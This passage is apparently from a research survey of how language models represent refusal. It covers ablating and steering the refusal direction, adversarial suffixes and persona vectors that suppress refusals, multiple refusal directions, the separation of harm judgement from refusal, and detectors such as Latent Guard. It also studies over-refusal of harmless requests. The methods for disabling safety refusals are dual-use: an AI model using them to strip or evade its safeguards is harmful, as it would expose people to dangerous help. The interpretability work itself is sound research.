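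Ablation had little effect on general ability. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school maths problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse. These results are evidence against the possibility that ablation stopped refusals by damaging the whole model. They also mean that anyone with a model's weights can largely disable its refusals, which Arditi and colleagues take as a sign that current safety training is brittle.

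Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction also matters when nobody edits the activations. Appending certain strings of nonsense text to a harmful request stops a model from refusing it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that one such string lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This result comes from one string in one model and is consistent with two explanations. The model may have represented the request as less harmful because those heads no longer attended to the harmful words, or it may still have represented the harm, but this no longer led to a refusal.

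### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction sufficient for refusal because adding it makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, and necessary because the model stops refusing when they ablate it. Both claims hold for the models and prompts they tested, with the rest of the network running as usual.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example of what intervention results can show. If intervening on a direction changes how often a model refuses, that shows a causal effect under the test conditions, but it doesn't show that the direction is the only route to refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half were worded in a way that readers could take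 as stronger than the method supports.

The claim that the refusal direction is necessary for refusal needs qualifying. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 models and tested them on a set of harmful instructions, with and without Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the instructions without the prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Much of the refusal therefore seems to have survived the removal of the direction when the system prompt was present. The Qwen models behaved about the same with and without a system prompt, and further tests suggested that the wording of the Llama prompt didn't fully explain the difference.

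Refusals unrelated to harm are another exception. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B that one direction was enough to cause or prevent refusals of harmful requests. They then gave the models harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, with an instruction to refuse everything. Directions from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests did not fully account for these refusals. Even sets of five directions, built from examples of refusing and agreeing to harmless requests, failed to control them reliably.

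So a model can decline without the refusal direction. The direction seems to be part of the reaction to harmful requests that safety training produces, and a model instructed to decline in its prompt may treat this like any other instruction about how to reply. This is some evidence about what the direction represents, but it doesn't show whether that is a judgement that the request is harmful or the decision to refuse that normally follows.

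No single layer's ablation seems to be necessary either. In a small 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating each layer's own difference-in-means direction stopped 97 of 100 refusals. Doing the same at every layer except layer 12, whose direction had worked best when ablated at every layer, stopped 98. The experimenter concluded that the model mediates refusal redundantly across layers. But whatever layer 12 writes is still in the residual stream at layer 13, where the next ablation can remove it if the two layers' directions are similar, so the result doesn't show that the model stores separate copies of the refusal signal.

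### Steering towards a compliant persona

If adding the refusal direction were always enough to cause refusal, it should restore refusals that another intervention has suppressed. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by contrasting system prompts that asked for complete, direct answers with prompts that asked for evasion. Adding this direction at layer 20 lowered Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

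Zhong and Li then added the refusal direction back. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector was added, raised Llama's refusal rate to only 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. They conclude that the persona acts late in the network, where the model turns the refusal signal into words, and that the model still computes the signal but does not express it. The persona vector and the refusal direction had a cosine of only −0.18 in Llama, so the persona vector does not simply cancel the refusal direction.

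The contrast between early and late layers shows that the refusal direction is sufficient only when later layers respond to it as usual. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, but Zhong and Li had added the vector at that same layer, so the removal mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the vector had not yet been added. The removals at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. They restored the refusal rate to 85.9% and 49.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6%.

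The vector may represent willingness to answer as much as a persona, because several of the contrasting system prompts told the model outright to refuse or withhold information.

Llama did not comply with every request it stopped refusing. Zhong and Li sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and "degenerate" replies, which they describe as typically incoherent or off-topic. Under persona steering, 42.2% of Llama's replies were harmful answers and 56.2% were degenerate. But even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies were classed as degenerate. An unmodified model is unlikely to produce nonsense that often, so some of these replies were probably deflections that contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The label for harmful answers also has problems. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at layer 14, 95.8% of Llama's replies were labelled harmful answers because Llama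 Guard flagged nearly all of them, but two other judges found almost no harmful information in them.

### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model must begin refusing or answering in the first words of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so whether it refuses could be determined before, during or after the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, investigated when this happens in four open-weight models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they sampled five chains of thought and five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less when they came from the same chain of thought, so the reasoning has a causal effect on whether the model refuses.

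They then examined prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. On a prompt asking for help with identity theft, replies scored 0.98 for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1 when the reasoning began with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do this. Both sentences describe the same request, so these refusals look more like learned associations with particular wording than considered judgements. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

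Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions, from either the last tokens of the prompt or the reasoning tokens. Ablating them increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. The ablation was therefore less specific to refusal, which weakens the claim that one direction mediates it.

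Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of steering on the final reply from its effect on the reasoning. They used the same small Llama model and 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. They steered the model towards compliance by subtracting a difference-in-means vector taken from either the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning.

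| Chain of thought | Steering during the final reply | Replies that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Direction from before the reasoning | 39% |
| Original | Direction from after the reasoning | 43% |
| None | Direction from before the reasoning | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Direction from before the reasoning | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% |

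The source of the direction made little difference, since 39% and 43% are only four prompts apart. Letting the model rewrite its reasoning under steering mattered much more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning counteracts the steering by rebuilding the refusal signal. The 70% figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because they don't report how often the unsteered model complies without reasoning, and some of the increase could come from the lack of reasoning alone. The last row is more convincing, because text the model had written under steering reversed almost half of the refusals even with no steering during the reply.

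Yang and colleagues describe refusal as jointly encoded in the activations and the chain of thought. The written reasoning can only affect the reply through later activations, so the contrast is between what one direction captures and everything else the text contributes. If the model hasn't settled its decision by the end of the prompt, a score taken there can't be a reading of the final decision. These results come from one small model, however, and an early reading could still predict the outcome well in a model whose reasoning nearly always reached the same conclusion.

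### From control to meaning

Cutting the wire to a smoke alarm's siren silences the siren, and running a current through the wire sets it off. The wire is necessary and sufficient for the noise, in the sense used here. But the experiment doesn't show whether the current measures the amount of smoke or is just the command to sound. Interfering with the sensor, the circuit board or the siren itself would give the same result.

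Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, propose a similar chain for refusal. In their account, the early and middle layers compute whether the request should be refused, and the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction. Later layers use that result to produce a refusal. To study the first step, they looked in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B for sparse autoencoder features that would most increase the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15. They used three requests that the model normally answers, including one about how to get a client to pay for a service.

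Adding an early feature related to scams made the model refuse the payment request, saying it would not help anyone scam people. When the model was asked about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, adding a feature for infectious disease made it refuse and mention a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding features that plainly concern the content of a request can therefore produce refusals too, so a direction's ability to cause refusals is not enough to show that it represents refusal.

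When Lee, Breck and Arditi added the refusal direction itself, the model refused the payment request and then wrote that asking for money in exchange for a service "is a legitimate business practice". This suggests but doesn't establish that the added vector caused a refusal without causing the model to classify the request as harmful. The same reply then warned about fraud and extortion, and a reader of the post objected that, as in the yoga example, the model may have refused first and generated a justification afterwards. The researchers also wrote the three prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

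Interventions far downstream can change mainly the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating a group of refusal-related features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B changed refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A score based on stock refusal phrases could count such a warning as a successful intervention, even though the model still hadn't helped.

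An experiment on chains of thought shows the same problem with late steps more directly. Models often mention candidate answers while they reason. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes replacing a model's internal state just before such a mention with a state from elsewhere. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. The state just before an output has to contain whatever later layers need to produce it, so changing the next words this way is, in the paper's phrase, "close to expected". Arditi and colleagues took most of their directions from the last token of the chat template, which is also just before the output when a model has no chain of thought. Leaving out the last layers makes it less likely that such a direction only controls particular words,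 but it could still represent anything from a judgement of harm to a general command to refuse.

Many different vectors can affect refusal through largely the same connections in a model, so steering successfully with one vector and tracing its effects doesn't establish that the model normally uses that vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal steering through three small models and found that about a tenth of the connections between components accounted for 85% of it. In two of the models, they compared vectors built in three different ways. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another but acted through largely the same connections. In one model, a version of the vector with all but 9 of its 3,072 entries set to zero worked almost as well as the original on one test.

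Cheng and colleagues also found the vocabulary words closest to each attention head's output when the head receives the steering vector. These included words of refusal, such as "forbidding" and "never", and words of harm, such as "malignant" and "sickening". The words are a selection from each head's top 20, but they suggest that harm and refusal remain mixed after the vector has entered the network.

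A successful intervention can also put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as the natural change in activations in one model and 77 times in another. At the natural length, they did almost nothing. This objection applies less to the refusal vector, because its length is the natural distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. But Arditi and colleagues added it at every token, including tokens where the two kinds of request may normally differ much less.

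Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, then edited the activations at the token that recorded part of the state, without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. This is good evidence that the edited activations represented the state, because later computation used them that way.

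For refusal, this standard requires measuring more than the refusal rate. If the direction represents harmfulness, adding it should also change whatever else depends on harmfulness, such as the model's answer when asked whether the request would hurt anybody. If it represents only the decision to refuse, the model should refuse a harmless request but still describe it as harmless.

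## Comparisons of refusal directions with one another

Arditi and colleagues selected one refusal direction per model, but other vectors can also stop or cause refusals, and models refuse requests for reasons other than harm. If a model has several refusal directions, a low score on one of them doesn't show that the model is about to comply. Researchers have compared refusal directions by the angles between them and by what the model does when they are added or removed, and the two methods often give different results.

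### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues extended their search algorithm, which looks for a vector with the desired effects, from single vectors to whole regions. They start with N perpendicular vectors of length 1, b₁ to b_N, and consider every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

In two dimensions this region is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is like the corner of a room. The region is called a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. Adding more of any such direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without disturbing its replies to harmless ones.

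A model can have infinitely many refusal directions even when its decision depends on a single sum. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 4. It refuses a harmful request at (3, 3). Ablating the direction (1, 0) moves the request to (0, 3), and ablating (0, 1) moves it to (3, 0), so the model answers in both cases. Adding five units of either direction, or of any direction between them, to a harmless request at (0, 0) causes a refusal. Adding (1, −1) has no effect because the two changes cancel, which is why the cone excludes negative weights.

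To find cones in real models, Wollschläger and colleagues repeatedly sampled directions from a candidate cone and adjusted its basis vectors to improve the samples' effects. They also optimised the effects of the basis vectors themselves, which lie at the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. They then ablated 256 directions sampled from each finished cone, one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

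The number of dimensions depends partly on how weak a direction one will accept. In the Qwen models, the least effective directions got much weaker as the cone gained dimensions, and this happened faster in smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues used a four-dimensional cone in later tests because performance dropped significantly with more dimensions. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one.

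### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves an activation's projection onto the other unchanged at the point of ablation. But later layers compute from the altered activation and may write less of the other direction than they otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one and found that, on 128 harmful instructions, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

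They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if ablating one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. By penalising such changes during the search, they found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each new direction was less effective, but all of them did clearly better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together prevented more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce this improvement.

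The model's input can also affect these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues appended text to harmful requests and optimised that text to suppress one of the independent directions. This succeeded in 36% of cases, about as often as ablating the direction itself.

They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal. Their results are good evidence that several separable signals contribute to refusal, but these signals could still be combined into one decision, like the two coordinates in the example above. They also acknowledge that using the same prepared answers and refusals to search for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

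### Eleven kinds of refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for different vectors that affect the same refusals, whereas *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* starts from 11 categories of refusal. These include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, tasks the model cannot perform, and questions that treat the model as human. For each category, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts that call for that kind of refusal and on 32 benign prompts.

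In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests and a direction for general safety had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Most pairs fell in between. When the researchers recomputed directions using new prompts from the same category, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.97 within each of the nine subcategories they checked, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

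They then steered the models with each direction on 200 test prompts, half of which called for a refusal. At the main steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The researchers describe the directions as one shared control knob, because they all trade refusal against over-refusal in nearly the same way. But differences between directions are hard to detect when a model refuses almost everything.

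The differences are clearer at 30% of that strength. All 11 directions produced refusals on 91–99% of the prompts that called for them, but the four for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests made Gemma refuse 38–40% of benign prompts, compared with 56–82% for the other seven. Doubling the strength for those four raised their over-refusal to 47–71%, so much of the gap seems to reflect differences in the strength each direction needs. The trade-off is similar across directions, but "nearly identical" overstates the similarity.

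Ablation results vary more. Removing a safety direction from Gemma stopped nearly all refusals in most of the safety categories, but the model still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the four other categories. On prompts from all the categories, ablating the crimes direction alone reversed 14% of Gemma's refusals, and ablating any one of the other ten directions reversed fewer than 5%. Ablating a direction built from short, flatly refused questions across the categories reversed 79% on average over five samples.

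The researchers take this as evidence of a common refusal component. However, a direction from a filtered set of prompts in just one safety collection reversed 76%, while their ordinary direction from the same collection reversed 2%. The choice of examples within a category may therefore matter as much as mixing categories.

### A shared core and features for style

The direction also affects the reason the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the humanising direction replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it couldn't understand the question. On 25 harmful prompts, Gemma cited its nature or abilities in all its refusals under the humanising direction, and safety or ethics in all those under the professional-advice direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where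 safety was the most common reason even under the humanising direction. The added vector, not the request, evidently produced the claim about being an AI, so the reason a steered model gives is poor evidence of why it refused.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* explains these results with sparse autoencoder features. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active before justified refusals than before answers to benign prompts. They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features across categories. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were in all 11 lists, whereas two random lists of that length would share about 61. According to the paper, the shared features form a reusable core that makes the model refuse, and less widely shared features determine the style and subject of the refusal. In this explanation, steering along any of the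 directions increases the activity of the core features, so the model refuses in every case but in different words.

This would explain how directions can point different ways and still have similar effects. But the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the categories used the same benign prompts, which would push the same features up their lists. Since few features are active at any one token, lists this long may also include many that hardly respond to either group. Some of the shared features also got quite different descriptions depending on the texts used to interpret them. With the combined data, one feature was labelled as a request for communications that harm the public, but with another set it was labelled as a request for an unsupported medium, such as audio.

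The categories also differ in topic, so the researchers rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then rebuilt the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects of the expected kind, and two had none. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests gave strong evidence of this.

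### Ignorance, ambiguity and safety

A model that says it can't provide a phone number may be protecting someone's privacy, or it may not recognise the name. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of four prompts to compare these two kinds of refusal. The prompts in each set share a topic and format. One asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another asks for something sensitive or harmful, and the other two are closely matched versions of these that the model should answer. They tested three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

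Son and colleagues computed one direction for ignorance and one for safety, each from its own matched controls. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Each direction, rescaled to length 1, also has a projection of 0.92–0.95 onto the line halfway between them. These projections follow arithmetically from the cosines, so they are not additional evidence of similarity, and even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

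They also tested how well probes transfer between safety and ignorance cases. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of ignorance cases correctly, about as well as it did on safety cases. A probe trained on ignorance cases classified only 58–63% of safety cases correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The ignorance probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it classify harmful requests.

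The part of the ignorance direction not shared with the safety direction became prominent only in the final layers. Son and colleagues interpreted the directions in those layers by finding which vocabulary words each would make more likely. The shared component made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely, while the difference between the directions separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". They describe the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. The order of the layers fits this account, but they didn't test it by changing the grounds while holding an early commitment fixed. The difference in the final layers might only select words for a reason that the model had already represented in another form.

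Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added a third case, ambiguous questions. They built 64 pairs of prompts for each kind of abstention, meaning any case where the model withholds an answer. The pairs differ only in the part that should trigger it:

- For ambiguity, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with or without the year that identifies the version.
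- For missing knowledge, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented novel.
- For safety, they asked for a tutorial on picking a lock or on drafting a meal plan.

In Qwen3 4B, the directions with the strongest effects had low cosine similarities of 0.19 for knowledge and safety, 0.16 for ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. But steering with one direction often affected other kinds of abstention. For example, the model said it didn't recall Susie Trenton, a made-up film character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who had supposedly played her. Interventions with the knowledge and safety directions affected all three kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected knowledge cases but not safety ones.

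The matched pairs also gave more effective directions than prompts from unrelated collections. This contrasts with the earlier finding that topic-matched contrasts did not produce a useful refusal direction, possibly because Itai and colleagues rescaled every direction to length 1 before steering, so vectors shortened by matching were not at a disadvantage. They also tested on prompts built the same way as the matched pairs, which probably favoured the directions from those pairs.

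### Justified and mistaken refusals

If a direction tracked only the decision to refuse, it should be the same for justified and mistaken refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared the directions for the two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. In the mistaken refusals, the model declined harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. Activations for mistaken refusals also stayed close to activations for the same task when the model performed it, and did not form a separate refusal cluster.

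Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single global direction is unsuitable for reducing over-refusal. Ablating the global justified-refusal direction lowered mistaken refusals from 55% to 25% and justified ones from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the steering to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and left justified ones at 30%. Ablating the global direction greatly reduced both kinds, but it removed more of the justified refusals, which developers would want to keep. The evidence is thin because the study included only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and ran each experiment once.

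### What a cosine can show

These cosines range from close to 0 to above 0.9, sometimes for what seems to be the same comparison:

| Refusals compared | Source | Model and layer | Answered prompts subtracted | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Same pool | 0.92 |
| Missing knowledge and safety | Son and colleagues | Six models, layer with the highest cosine | Separate matched sets | 0.70–0.79 |
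| Missing knowledge and safety | Itai and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, layers 19 and 17 | Separate matched sets | 0.19 |
| Mistaken and justified | Maskey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | Same pool | 0.41 |
| Mistaken and justified | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Same pool | 0.10 |

Interpreting a cosine requires knowing what unrelated vectors would give. The random vectors that Itai and colleagues tried had cosines within about 0.02 of zero with their directions, so by that standard even 0.09 is more than chance. But activations vary more in some directions than in others. If two differences in means both lie mainly in the few directions where activations vary most, they can have a large cosine without having anything to do with refusal. In a plane, for example, the cosine of two random directions has an average magnitude of 0.64. Cosines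 at the last token before the reply are especially hard to interpret because activations there vary along few dimensions.

Subtracting the same answered, benign prompts from both groups also raises the cosine. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the benign prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign average meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine of 0.41 between the directions for mistaken and justified refusals could therefore arise without any component specific to refusing. The other two studies avoid this problem by using matched controls.

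A more demanding baseline is the same comparison in an untrained model. In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace compared directions for seven categories of harm at 39 points in the training of the open model Olmo 3 7B. The directions already showed some of the final pattern at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything, with privacy further from the other categories. Maruyama and Pace suggest that shared wording or sentence structure is responsible. The post is a weak source, but adding this check would make the comparisons of refusal directions in the table more convincing.

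The two results for knowledge and safety refusals conflict less than their cosines suggest. Both studies found that the directions partly overlap and that effects carry over from one kind of refusal to the other. Son and colleagues used the same topics and request formats for both kinds, and reported the layer where the directions were most alike. Itai and colleagues used a different model, with trivia questions for one kind and instructions for the other, and compared directions from different layers. Any of these differences could lower the cosine, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

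Two refusal directions with a low cosine can still act through largely the same connections, as the vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared did. Two directions with a high cosine can also differ in the small component that matters for a particular behaviour. Cosines alone therefore can't show whether a model has one refusal mechanism or several. The steering results suggest that different kinds of refusal share some mechanisms, while the ablation results suggest that no single direction accounts for all of them.

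### Directions or neurons

Given these difficulties, a direction may not be the right unit of analysis, and one alternative is the neuron. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, neurons aren't arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

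Researchers turned to directions and sparse autoencoders partly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used these neurons to trace which parts of a model cause an output.

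Explanations in terms of neurons and directions are compatible, because each neuron writes to the residual stream along a direction. The refusal direction could be the combined output of many neurons, each responding to something more specific, such as weapons, private data or an unfamiliar name. Identifying those neurons would help show whether a refusal to explain bomb-making and a refusal to discuss an invented novel come from the same computation, which the angle between two averages can't show. Researchers would still need an intervention to determine whether a given neuron represents the harm, the decision to refuse or the wording of the apology.

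## Experiments that separate judging harm from deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that tracks the judgement of harm usually gives similar scores to one that tracks the decision to refuse. To tell them apart, researchers need requests that a model judges harmful but answers, or judges harmless but refuses, or an intervention that changes only the judgement or only the decision. Zhao and colleagues tried both approaches, and argue that models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had left open what the refusal direction represents.

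### Requests that the model gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues took plain instructions, without any jailbreak wording, and sorted them by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The activations for refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones form two clusters. The researchers then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmless instructions it refused and harmful ones it accepted, and measured which cluster each activation was closer to. An accepted harmful instruction should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations cluster by harmfulness, and near the accepted harmless ones if they cluster by behaviour.

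When a model refused a harmless instruction, its activations tended to lie near the harmless cluster at the last token of the instruction, but near the refused cluster at the last token of the template. When it accepted a harmful instruction, they tended to lie near the harmful cluster at the first of these tokens and near the accepted cluster at the second. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

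Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the result at the template token, which clustering alone can't rule out. The model may have misjudged these requests, accepting some harmful ones as harmless. The activations there could then still track its judgement of harm, and the clusters would match its behaviour only because the behaviour followed from that mistaken judgement.

Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, also separate judging harm from deciding to refuse. They generally had low refusal scores, but some still had high harmfulness scores. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar result using a probe for harmful requests, which had an AUROC of 0.946 at its best layer. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe scored the prompt as dangerous at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

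### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as a difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so the refusal rate can't show how they differ.

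The researchers therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite words. It works as follows:

1. Take a request, such as one to make a cake, and state it as something the user wants.
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Check the answer without steering. It should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
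4. Steer with each direction and see whether the answer changes.

"No" resembles a refusal, while "Certainly" is how a model might begin to comply. A vector that only promotes the language of refusal should therefore produce "No". A vector that makes the model regard the request as harmful should produce "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
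|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. The same vector makes the model refuse an ordinary request but say "Certainly" here, so it can't simply be promoting refusal. A change in the model's judgement of harm explains both effects.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The model would have answered "No" for the cake anyway, so the vector may have left its judgement unchanged, or it may have changed the judgement while also making the word "No" more likely. The bomb example suggests that the vector does make "No" more likely, since adding it made the model answer that a request for a bomb could not cause harm. The vector probably promoted "No" because the word sounds like a refusal, not because it changed the model's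 judgement that bombs are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the refusal direction mostly encodes shallow refusal signals. But the task can't show that the direction has no effect on judgement. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would have made a cleaner test.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task with the harmfulness direction and found an effect that held up in only one of two models. Steering reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that used vectors of equal length and compared them with a random direction. In that test, the harmfulness direction even pushed answers slightly towards "safe".

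### The harmfulness reading as a detector

If a model represents a request as harmful even when the model complies, that representation could be used to flag the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was correct 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. Across the jailbreak methods, Latent Guard performed as well as Llama Guard or better.

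These persuasion prompts were all harmful, so 75% is the share that Latent Guard caught, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which is some evidence that it doesn't flag every request that looks suspicious.

The harmfulness reading also hardly changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Their project page adds that the refusal reading hardly changed either. If so, the refusal reading stayed high in models that no longer refused, so it can't have been tracking what those models were going to do.

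### What refusal responds to in OLMo-3

A model that refuses a request might draw on everything it represents about right and wrong, or only on a narrower representation of the request as dangerous. Reblitz-Richardson tested these possibilities in OLMo-3 7B.

The experiment used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral character. One illustrative pair contrasts a plan to embezzle an employer's funds with a plan to handle them honestly. The method, known as patching, takes activations from one run of the model and inserts them into another. Here, Reblitz-Richardson inserted content from one request of a pair into the run on the other, at the point where attention heads write to the decision token. This is a template token shortly before the reply. The patch changes two readings there:

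- the projection onto the refusal direction;
- the projection onto a judgement direction, which separates activations that precede an approving moral judgement from those that precede a disapproving one.

Next, Reblitz-Richardson restricted the patch to a "moral subspace". This consists of the k directions along which matched moral and neutral texts differ most. For each reading, the transfer is

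R(k) = effect of the patch restricted to k directions / effect of the full patch

A transfer of 1 would mean that these k directions carry everything in the request that affects the reading.

| Directions included (k) | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

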